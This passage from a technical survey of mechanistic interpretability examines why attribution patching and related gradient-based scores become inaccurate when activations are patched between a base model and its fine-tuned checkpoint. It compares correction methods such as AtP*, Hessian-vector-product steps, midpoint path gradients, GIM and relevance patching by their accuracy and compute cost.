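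Some of the variation in EAP scores across prompts reflects real differences in an edge's effect. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. The average score can still be fairly precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 500 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 4.5% of the mean. A hard cutoff turns small differences in score into edges that appear or disappear, so comparing average scores with their uncertainties should be more reliable than comparing lists of the edges that pass the cutoff.

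The choice of path also matters, which complicates adapting EAP-IG to two checkpoints. For the name task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that interpolating inputs gave exactly the median circuit across the settings they tried, while interpolating activations gave a circuit with a Jaccard index of only 0.04 to that median. The median favoured input interpolation because most of the settings used it. Still, evidence that the usual EAP-IG works well is only weak evidence that a version that interpolates activations would too.

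The mixture of prompts can also create apparent differences between checkpoints. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and ranked Gemma-2-2B's edges for each group. The rankings fell into roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers does not change the sum. Comparisons between two checkpoints should therefore use the same prompts in the same proportions.

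Patching between checkpoints removes one source of variation because it needs no corrupted prompts. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which different corruptions for the same task led to different circuits. Their method avoids corrupted prompts by looking for gradient directions shared by paraphrases of a prompt.

A stable circuit may still have little to do with the behaviour being studied. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They used EAP-IG to score components and neurons instead of edges, and took the top 10% for each prompt as that prompt's circuit. They built each task's circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of its prompt circuits.

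| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belonged to the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The same components recurred across a task's prompts, but they were also largely the same for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks. Neurons were much more specific to a task but seldom recurred across its prompts.

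The attribution method also greatly affected which components were in a circuit. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average component-level Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching, another gradient-based method, found for the same task averaged only 0.23.

In the moral-feedback model, the high-scoring MLP blocks might therefore be much the same for moral verdicts as for addition. Scoring an unrelated task in the same two checkpoints would show which components are specific to the verdicts. The two checkpoints should also differ on the unrelated task, since otherwise there would be no change to attribute to components.

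## Why do the scores fail when the two models' activations differ greatly?

Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate as an activation moves from the recipient's value to the donor's. This is usually close to true over a short distance, but the rate can change considerably over a long one. Researchers comparing two checkpoints can't shorten this distance, because training has already set it.

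### The two parts of the error

Let $E$ be the exact effect of a patch minus its attribution score. *When Attribution Patching Lies* splits this error into

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the activation difference. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, taken at the recipient's own value. The product $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is a single number, the curvature in the direction of the patch. It measures how quickly the slope starts to change as the activation leaves the recipient's value. Positive curvature makes the true effect higher than the score, and negative curvature makes it lower.

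The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ accounts for changes in the curvature between the two models' activations. If the curvature changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the remainder is no larger than $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the length of the activation difference.

Doubling the activation difference doubles the score, but it multiplies the curvature term by four and the upper bound on the remainder by eight. An estimate that is 5% off for a small difference may be 10% off when the difference is twice as large, and much further off when it is larger still.

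The limit on the remainder usually holds in practice. *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimated $L$ from the curvature at three points along each patch, and the resulting limit held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Some violations are unsurprising because three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest. Most of the violations in GPT-2 were in the first layer.

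### One token's share of attention

Attention provides a simple example of a large error. For each earlier token, a head computes a raw score, then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum to get the attention weights. If a patch changes only one token's raw score, that token's weight is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $x$ is its raw score minus the logarithm of the other tokens' summed exponentials. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is $s(1-s)$.

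The table gives the change in the attention weight for three moves, with the slope taken at one end or the other.

| Move in $x$ | Slope taken at | Estimate from slope | Curvature term | Remainder | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3.5 | −4 | 0.0088 | 0.0021 | 0.0004 | 0.0113 |
| −4 to 2 | −4 | 0.106 | 0.306 | 0.450 | 0.863 |
| −4 to 2 | 2 | 0.630 | 1.439 | −1.206 | 0.863 |
| −4 to 4 | −4 or 4 | 0.141 | 0.545 | 0.278 | 0.964 |

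For the short move, the slope gives 78% of the true change, and the curvature term supplies most of the rest. For the move from −4 to 2, the slope at −4 gives only 12%, and the slope at 2 gives 73%. Adding the curvature term at 2 would raise the estimated change to 2.07, which is impossible for a weight that can't exceed 1.

Suppose the token is "without" in the diary prompt, and that each unit of attention to it raises the base model's metric by 3. A patch that moves $x$ from −4 to 2 raises the metric by 2.59, or 65% of the gap of 4. The patch's attribution score is 0.32, or 8% of the gap. A researcher who tested only the highest-scoring components might never patch this one.

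Scoring in both directions would reveal the problem here, because the slopes at −4 and 2 give very different scores. It would not help with the move from −4 to 4, because the curve is equally flat at both ends and both directions give 0.141 when the true change is 0.964. Agreement between the two directions is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

### Known failures in attention and normalisation

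Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of saturation causes attribution patching to miss important components. In Pythia-12B, they compared each component's exact effect with its attribution score on a pair of prompts. Many of the important components with low attribution scores were queries and keys, the vectors a head multiplies together to get its raw attention scores. Patching them often changed an attention weight by a large amount, as expected if the gradient came from a flat part of the curve.

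The product of a query and a key can also make a score too high. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example in which both depend on the same input $X = 3$. The query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, so the product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient-based estimate of the drop is 360 because it includes the full effect of $X$ once through the query and once through the key.

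The product is $20X^2$, so the curvature term in the error formula accounts for the whole error and the remainder is zero. If $X$ starts at zero, the slope and the predicted gain are both zero, although the true gain is 180. With two checkpoints, patching in one direction could therefore overstate a component's effect by a factor of two, while patching in the other could miss it entirely. In a real model, many components contribute to each query and key, so the distortion for any one of them is usually smaller.

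Edin and colleagues also describe a problem they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens and takes the same information from each. If a patch removes its attention to one of them, that attention shifts to the other token because the weights must still add up to 1, and the head's output stays the same.

The gradient shows why such tokens score near zero. If $r_j$ is token $j$'s raw score, $s_j$ its weight and $g_j$ the slope of the metric with respect to that weight, then

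$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial r_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

When all the tokens with substantial weights are equally useful, the differences in brackets are zero. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The attribution score is accurate for a patch to one token's raw attention score, because the exact effect is also close to zero. But neither number measures what would happen if those tokens lost their attention together.

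Normalisation causes errors in every layer. Before each block, the model rescales the residual stream, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a patch adds a vector at right angles to it. The gradient predicts no change in length. If the added vector has length 1, this is nearly true, and rescaling shrinks the original stream by only 0.5%. If the added vector has length 10, the original stream shrinks by 29%. If this happens just before the output matrix, and the original stream would have contributed 3 to the logit difference, the first patch lowers that contribution by 0.015 and the second by 0.88.

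Attribution patching can miss a component just as badly when the component's effects nearly cancel, which is the other cause of misses that Kramár and colleagues found. If a head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, overstating the second effect by 10% shrinks the estimated total from 0.10 to 0.01. They checked three neurons whose importance attribution patching had badly underestimated. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total, so later layers must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so its effects through different later layers may have cancelled one another.

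### Curvature in the later layers

The main finding of *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026) is that most of the error comes from the part of the network after the patched component. For individual neurons in three model families, the curvature of the metric through the whole later network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own nonlinear function. The two curvatures were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$), and correcting the scores with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

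This comparison is less conclusive for neurons than it looks. Let $z$ be a neuron's input and $y = f(z)$ its output. By the chain rule, the curvature of the metric with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{d^2m}{dy^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{dm}{dy}\,f''(z).$$

The neuron's own curvature $f''(z)$ is multiplied by $dm/dy$, the effect of its output on the metric. The study's correction, $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, leaves out that factor. A neuron with a sharply curved function may have no influence on the answer, so a low correlation and a poor correction are to be expected.

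The study's own error measurements also suggest that a neuron's function matters. They give the median relative error for several kinds of component.

| What the patch replaces | Models | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4–7% |
| Neuron output | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4–6% |
| Neuron input | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 small | 33–35% |
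| Residual stream | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small | 42–45% |
| Whole MLP layer output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% |

Replacing a neuron's input has the same exact effect as replacing its output, because both leave the neuron in the same state. Yet in Pythia-2.8B, the gradient estimate had a median error of 35% for inputs and 6% for outputs. The two estimates differ only in that the one for inputs also passes the gradient through the neuron's activation function, so that step must cause much of the larger error. Researchers can avoid this added error by scoring neuron outputs.

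The finding is more convincing for attention heads. A head's output passes only through a matrix before it joins the residual stream, so any curvature must come from later layers. The same holds for the residual stream and whole MLP layers. Their errors are large mainly because the patches are large, as Nanda warned when introducing the method.

The median error can be low even when the errors are large for the components that matter most. In GPT-2 small, one attention head that responds to repeated names has the seventh-largest exact effect on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Its attribution score was 4.4 times too small, so it ranked 27th.

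Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate, because the errors can be consistent across prompts. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four GPT-2 heads accounted for 80% of the total error. A head whose gradient estimate was wrong on one set of prompts tended to have a similar error, with the same sign, on another set.

### What is different about two checkpoints

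All of these accuracy tests used pairs of prompts in one model. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, for example, the prompts usually differed by a single random token or a swapped name. The same mathematics applies to two checkpoints, but the activation differences have other causes and may be much larger. Researchers have measured several kinds of difference between checkpoints, but we can still only infer how these affect attribution scores.

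**Differences build up with depth.** The difference between the two models' residual streams is the sum of the differences between their blocks' outputs so far. With 16 layers that each contribute a difference of length 1, the total has length 4 if the directions are unrelated and 16 if they are all the same.

Laubrock measured related changes between six base models and their post-trained versions, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same arrangement. The prompts contained a text and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. For three model families, similarity stayed between 0.97 and 0.999 at the tokens of the text, but its median fell to between 0.65 and 0.85 at the last prompt token. In the Gemma models, the medians were about 0.8 for the text and 0.2 to 0.3 for the last token. The differences are largest at the last token, where the answer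 forms and a scan's accuracy matters most.

Scores do not necessarily get worse with every layer, because a later component has fewer nonlinear steps after it. In GPT-2 small, the typical estimate of $L$ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such decline. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the warning signs of large errors were concentrated in layers 11 to 15 of 24. With two checkpoints, larger activation differences in later layers would increase the error while gentler curvature would reduce it, so the worst layers could be almost anywhere.

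Template tokens may be the hardest to score because the two models' activations probably differ greatly there. The cache experiments showed that fine-tuned behaviour often depends on the template, but they measured the effect on the output, not the size of the activation difference.

In the base model whose chat-marker embeddings are exactly zero, the residual stream at those tokens starts at zero and stays small until the first blocks have written to it. Normalisation divides by the stream's length, and this operation is highly nonlinear near zero. The error bound in *When Attribution Patching Lies* assumes that the input to each normalisation layer is not close to zero. Scores from the first few layers at these tokens are therefore especially doubtful, although nobody seems to have tested them.

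**Narrow fine-tuning adds a constant offset.** In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. If fine-tuning had affected only the relevant subject, these averages should have been nearly meaningless.

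The differences between the two models' activations revealed what the fine-tuned model had been trained on. When the researchers added the average difference to the activations of a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included the phrase "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent with access to the differences worked out the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

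Let $b$ be this constant offset and $\delta'(x)$ the part of the difference that depends on the prompt. The score is then

$$s(x) = b\cdot g(x) + \delta'(x)\cdot g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient. If the offset pushes the base model towards "wrong", the first term is a real effect of fine-tuning and belongs in the score. But the offset also lengthens the activation difference on every prompt. Suppose it is three times as long as the prompt-specific part and at right angles to it. If the metric curves equally in all directions, the curvature error is ten times what it would be without the offset. Part of that error is similar on every prompt, so averaging would not remove it.

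The size of this problem probably depends on the training data. Broad chat training left little or no detectable offset, and adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts substantially weakened the offset. Some of the 33 models were trained on the same three kinds of harmful advice that Haseeb and Tahir used, so Haseeb and Tahir's models may well have such an offset too. That would make their 368-head scan a hard test for a gradient-based estimate. A moral-feedback model trained only on verdicts would be at similar risk of having an offset.

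Two models' activations can differ by a constant offset and still have a high similarity score. Laubrock's measure subtracts each model's average activation before comparing the two, so it would stay at 1 if fine-tuning had only added the same vector to every activation.

**The donor's activation may be one the recipient never produces.** When researchers patch between two prompts, the copied activation comes from running the same model on real text, so the recipient can produce it without patching. A fine-tuned model may produce activations that no text would elicit from the base model. The slope and curvature at the base model's usual activation are weak evidence of how its later layers respond to such an activation.

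The study of narrow fine-tuning gives some indirect evidence that this happens. It replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's along one direction at a time. For a Qwen model and a Llama model, this had almost no effect along randomly chosen directions. For Gemma 3 1B, even replacement along random directions made the model worse at predicting text, which the study attributes to a large divergence between the two versions.

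In another case, the base model could use the fine-tuned model's activations very well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied activations from a fine-tuned model into its base at layer 18. Copying only the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in the "Fourier planes", pairs of directions that can encode a quantity as an angle, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. So a large improvement can depend on a few directions that the base model can easily use, but they may not be the ones a researcher would expect.

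**A direction in activation space can change its meaning between the two models.** Laubrock trained simple classifiers (probes) to recognise AI-written text from one checkpoint's activations, then tested them on the other's. The probes worked almost as well at the tokens of the text, but at the last prompt token their loss in performance grew with depth. In the top third of the network, the separation between the two classes fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations. The probes usually still worked to some extent, so fine-tuning had reorganised the information at that token without completely replacing it.

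Suppose the base and fine-tuned models store their verdicts along directions 60 degrees apart. The verdict is −1 in the base model and +1 in the fine-tuned model, and the base model's metric rises by 2 for each unit along its own direction. If the directions matched, the patch would add 4 to the metric. Instead it adds 3, because only half of the fine-tuned model's verdict lies along the base model's direction. The attribution score is also 3, because the gradient points along that same direction. The score therefore predicts the patch's effect exactly, but neither number measures the full strength of the fine-tuned model's verdict.

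### When the exact patch is also misleading

Comparing the scores with exact patches can't detect this kind of drift, because it shows only whether the gradient predicted the result of the patch. The patch itself may be a poor test of what fine-tuning changed.

| Problem | Attribution score | Exact patch of one component |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated attention | Usually far too small | Measures the effect correctly |
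| Attention self-repair | Near zero | Also near zero, even if the components matter together |
| Drift in a direction's meaning | Too small | Too small by a similar amount |
| Disruption of the recipient | May look normal | Mixes the effect of training with damage |

Disruption is the hardest case to interpret. The gradient is computed on the unpatched recipient, so it contains little information about a breakdown that only a large patch would cause. If the score and the exact effect disagree for this reason, the exact effect isn't necessarily the better guide to the component's role.

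Laubrock's hybrids of two checkpoints include likely examples. On the task of recognising AI-written textbook summaries, the base Apertus model scored 0.43 and the version after supervised fine-tuning scored −0.04. Zero is chance, and a negative score means that the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. A hybrid with the fine-tuned model's first eight layers and the base model's other 24 scored −0.50, well below either model, while a hybrid with only the first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, well above them.

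Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids were reliably outside the range of the two original models. On the control task, judging factual statements, only one of 28 hybrids was outside that range, which makes it less likely that joining the models caused general damage. However, both models were good at judging the facts and close to chance on the summaries, where even a slight disturbance can change the order of the texts. Laubrock notes that a fairer control would have been another task near chance that fine-tuning had not affected.

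The damage is easier to see when a model writes freely. Loos and Eberle tested three fine-tuned models on turning English requests into structured commands. The models used the base model's cache for every token, including the ones they had just written. All three fell into repetition loops in 17% to 41% of their answers, so the drop in correct commands can't all be evidence that the skill depended on the fine-tuned cache. On most other tasks, the patched models remained coherent.

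These are very large patches. Haseeb and Tahir's models stayed coherent with five heads returned to their base outputs, and patching a single head or neuron should usually do less damage. So an estimate for one neuron is more likely to fail because of curvature than because the exact patch has broken the model.

When a metric compares two answer words, a drop in their total probability is a useful warning sign. The total was 0.39 in Laubrock's hybrid that scored −0.50, compared with 0.68 in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one. The logit difference alone would not show such a drop. If a patch lowered the logits of "wrong" and "fine" by the same large amount, their difference would stay the same even though both words now had almost no probability.

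## Which corrections reduce the error, and what do they cost?

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the gradient at the recipient's activation poorly predicts how the output changes between that activation and the donor's. Researchers have tried to reduce this error by recomputing part of the network, taking more gradients, adding a curvature term, altering the backward pass and measuring some of the errors directly. They tested all these corrections on pairs of prompts within one model. We found no tests between a base and a fine-tuned checkpoint, so we can only infer from the mathematics how well the corrections would work there.

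An exact patch takes only one forward pass, so a correction that needs several passes for every component is slower than the exact patching it is meant to replace.

### Recomputing attention

Kramár and colleagues devised two fixes, together called AtP\*, one of which deals with saturated attention. When a patch changes a head's query or key, the method computes the new attention weights directly, then multiplies the change in those weights by the metric's gradient with respect to them. If the base model receives the patch, the method scores queries by combining the fine-tuned model's queries with the base model's keys. Doing this for every query and key adds less compute than two forward passes per prompt.

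In the earlier example, a patch moved a token's relative attention score $x$ from −4 to 2, which raised its attention weight by 0.863 and the metric by 2.59. Extrapolating from the slope at −4 gives a rise in the metric of only 0.32. Recomputing the attention weight gives exactly 2.59, because the softmax was the only nonlinear step. But recomputing it doesn't correct for saturation in later layers. If a head in layer 10 changes what a head in layer 20 attends to, the layer 10 head's attribution score still depends on the slope of the layer 20 softmax.

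The other fix, GradDrop, is for components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. If $s_c^{(\ell)}$ is the score with layer $\ell$ blocked, the new score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|s_c^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

In this example, the head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers. The gradient overstates the second effect as 0.99, so the plain score is 0.01 instead of 0.10. If the negative effect runs through only one of 32 layers, blocking the gradient through that layer gives a score of 1.00, blocking it through the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking it through any of the other 30 gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is the sum over all 32 layers, 1.30, divided by 31. The result is about 0.042, which is still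 too low but about four times the plain score.

For the moral-feedback model, GradDrop would add 32 backward passes per prompt, which take about as much compute as 64 forward passes. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves this. A plain scan takes as much compute as four forward passes. Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the attention fix for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend only the attention fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

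GradDrop also discards signs, so a researcher would need to keep the plain scores alongside it.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reimplemented AtP\* and tested it on Pythia-410M. The error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neuron inputs.

### Averaging slopes along one component's path

Integrated gradients can follow an exact patch if only the patched component moves. With $n$ slopes taken at the midpoints of equal steps, the estimate is

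$$\hat\Delta_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_c\cdot\nabla_{a_c} m\Big(a_c+\tfrac{k-1/2}{n}\,\delta_c\Big).$$

For the move from −4 to 2, six midpoint slopes give an estimate of 0.867, within 0.5% of the true 0.863. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also finds that midpoint gradients closely approximate the exact effect when the patch is at the model's readout.

Unlike EAP-IG, this method needs $n$ forward and backward passes for every component. With ten slopes for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, that is 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates at about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching would need 1,024 forward passes per prompt, roughly one-thirtieth of the compute, so the method has no practical advantage for estimating single patches.

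It is more useful for dividing the effect of a larger patch among neurons. A researcher could move all the neurons in an MLP layer from their base values to their fine-tuned values in ten steps, then multiply each neuron's total change by its average slope across the steps. These scores would add up to nearly the effect of patching the whole layer. Covering 32 layers would take 320 forward and backward passes per prompt, regardless of how many neurons each layer has. But each score would be a neuron's share of the joint effect, which could differ from the effect of patching that neuron alone.

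### Adding the curvature term

The Hessian-vector-product (HVP) correction adds the first term that attribution patching leaves out:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a m\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The matrix $H$ of second derivatives would be enormous for a large activation, but the formula uses only its product with $\delta$. A backward pass gives the gradient $g=\nabla_a m$. With the computation of $g$ still in memory, a second backward pass differentiates the single number $g\cdot\delta$ with respect to the activation, holding $\delta$ fixed. This gives $H\delta$, and the correction is half the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$.

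The remaining error can grow with the cube of the length of $\delta$, so the correction can overshoot on a long patch. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ shorter ones:

1. Set the running total to zero and let $s=\delta/K$.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $K$, set the activation to $a+(k-1)s$ and run the later layers.
3. Compute the gradient $g_k$ there, then differentiate $g_k\cdot s$ to get $v_k$.
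4. Add $g_k\cdot s+\tfrac12\,s\cdot v_k$ to the total.

When patching from the fine-tuned model into the base model, $a$ is the base activation, $a+\delta$ is the fine-tuned activation, and all the derivatives come from the base model's later layers. The remaining error is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$, where $K$ is the number of steps and $L$ bounds how fast the curvature changes, so doubling the number of steps cuts this bound by a factor of four.

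The table applies these methods to the attention weight as $x$ moves from −4 to 2.

| Method | Estimated change | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at −4 | 0.106 | 1 |
| One HVP step | 0.412 | 2 |
| Two HVP steps | 1.128 | 4 |
| Five HVP steps | 0.888 | 10 |
| Six midpoint slopes | 0.867 | 6 |
| True change | 0.863 | – |

One HVP step recovers less than half of the true change, and two steps overshoot it because the second step starts at −1, where the curve is steepening fast but soon flattens. Midpoint slopes give a smaller error with fewer backward passes. In general, the error bound for $n$ midpoint slopes is a quarter of the bound for $n$ HVP steps, and each midpoint slope needs one backward pass instead of two.

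### Results across models

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested the corrections on attention heads. Its main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table shows six of its 14 tests, five on the name task and one on factual completion.

| Model and task | Plain | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Ten path slopes |
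|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patches were so long that the curvature at the start poorly represented the rest of the path. Fine-tuning could easily produce patches this long too, so applying a single step between checkpoints without checking it would be risky.

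Some of the remaining errors are suspiciously large. Averaging slopes along one head's own path should converge on the exact effect as more slopes are used, but 35 slopes still left an error of 18.5% on Pythia-410M. On the factual tasks, five HVP steps and ten path slopes level off at almost the same high error. These results suggest that the path estimates and the exact patches measured slightly different things, or that rounding affected one of them. The improvements on the name task in the other models are more convincing.

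The correction changed the overall ranking of heads very little, moving the rank correlation with exact patching by at most 0.015 in the tests that report it. On the GPT-2 name task, plain attribution patching already found 95% of the top 20 heads, and one HVP step found all of them. The GPT-2 head whose true rank is 7th rose from 27th to 12th, and its estimated effect rose from 0.17 to 0.40, against a true value of 0.77. A researcher who needs only a shortlist for exact patching could get much the same benefit by making the list longer.

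One HVP step cut the median error for neuron inputs in Pythia-410M from 35.2% to 11.7%. Scoring neuron outputs is still better, with an error of 4.3% before the correction and 4.0% after it.

### Can all components share one Hessian-vector product?

The correction would be cheap if one product served every component, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes computing it this way, with two backward passes per prompt. However, a shared product gives component $i$ the correction

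$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes its interactions with every other component $j$. Consider again the two heads that are both needed for the behaviour, with metric $-1+4AB$. Patching A alone into the base model has no effect, and its own curvature term is zero. The shared product nevertheless gives A and B a correction of 2 each, which is half their joint effect. This may be a sensible way to divide the effect of fine-tuning, but it doesn't predict a single patch. Since the study quotes costs both per prompt and per head, it is unclear which version produced its error figures.

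Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component avoids the interactions, but the compute time is hard to justify. In timings from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, one product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches.

That study also tried multiplying each component's activation difference by a random sign, 1 or −1, before computing a shared product, so that the interactions between components average out over many draws. But across all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the interactions were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature. At that ratio, reducing the noise to the size of the correction on one prompt would take about 6,000 draws ($77.2^2$), while patching every head exactly would take 1,152 runs.

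### Flagging unreliable scores

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. *When Attribution Patching Lies* defines a reliability score as its size relative to the plain attribution score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a m\cdot\delta|}.$$

A high value means the estimate is unreliable. In the logistic example, the value is 0.24 for the short move from −4 to −3.5 and 2.9 for the longer move from −4 to 2, so a threshold of 0.3 flags only the longer move.

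The study proposes screening all components with plain attribution patching and correcting only those above a threshold. On the GPT-2 name task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting everything, with 28% of the compute. At a threshold of 0.3, the method lowered the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, while correcting every head in those models lowered it by 72% to 90%.

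The claimed saving is doubtful, because computing $\tilde R$ requires $\delta^\top H\delta$, which is twice the one-step correction, so anyone who has computed the flag can already correct the score. Flagging can save time only on follow-ups that need more computation, such as extra HVP steps or an exact patch. The exact patch is the better choice, since it takes one forward pass and leaves no approximation error.

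The flags also produce many false positives. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The study also reports that the same threshold flagged 7% of components in this model, so the workload may depend heavily on which components and prompts the researcher uses.

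The error can also be large when $\tilde R$ is low. Suppose a token already receives half the attention, so $x=0$, and a patch moves $x$ to 6. Extrapolating from the slope there gives a rise of 1.5 in the token's weight, three times the true rise of 0.498. The curvature at $x=0$ is zero, so $\tilde R$ is also zero and the token is not flagged. When patching between checkpoints, exact patches of a few unflagged components would show how often this happens.

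### Changing the backward pass

Some methods keep the cost at one backward pass but change the rules for computing it. The method of Edin and colleagues, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes:

- It recomputes the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which flattens them, so that gradients through saturated attention are less likely to vanish.
- It treats the scale factor in each normalisation layer as a constant.
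- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, such as a query and a key.

Halving the gradient may be a bad idea when the two checkpoints are similar. The rule suits the removal of a component, whereas fine-tuning often changes an activation by a small fraction of its length. In the earlier example, where the product of a query and a key was $20X^2$, the plain gradient predicted twice the true effect of replacing $X=3$ with zero, so halving it gives the exact effect. But if fine-tuning only moves $X$ from 3 to 3.3, the product rises by 37.8, while the plain gradient predicts a rise of 36 and the halved gradient predicts 18.

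*RelP* (2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with coefficients that conserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. On 100 name prompts, its scores tracked exact patching more closely than plain gradient scores did in eight models. The improvement was mainly for patches to the residual stream and whole MLP outputs, where the plain gradient is least accurate. A model has so few of these patches that exact patching is usually practical, unless the researcher wants a separate score at every token of a long prompt.

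To compare two checkpoints, both methods would combine the usual activation difference with the modified backward pass through the recipient. In principle, neither would need retuning because their rules come from the architecture, although Edin and colleagues chose GIM's temperature of 2 by testing it on two text-classification datasets.

### Why the best method depends on the goal

GIM is very good at finding circuits but bad at estimating the effects of single patches. The evidence on circuits comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced to compare methods on the same models and tasks. Its circuit track includes the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, in models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B.

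A method ranks the edges, and the benchmark keeps the top fraction $k$ and disables the rest. The faithfulness $f(k)$ is the share of the full model's performance that remains. The benchmark summarises faithfulness over all circuit sizes in two ways:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower circuit-model distance (CMD). If circuits of every size performed 1.5 times as well as the full model, the CPR would be an excellent 1.5, but the CMD would be a poor 0.5. Circuits can outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find components that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain everything it does on a task. CMD is better suited to explaining fine-tuning, because a full explanation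 includes the components that oppose the change.

GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain EAP, but on CMD it was about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for CMD, because CMD ranks edges by absolute score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested relevance patching on Llama 3.1 and found that it had the best CMD score on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

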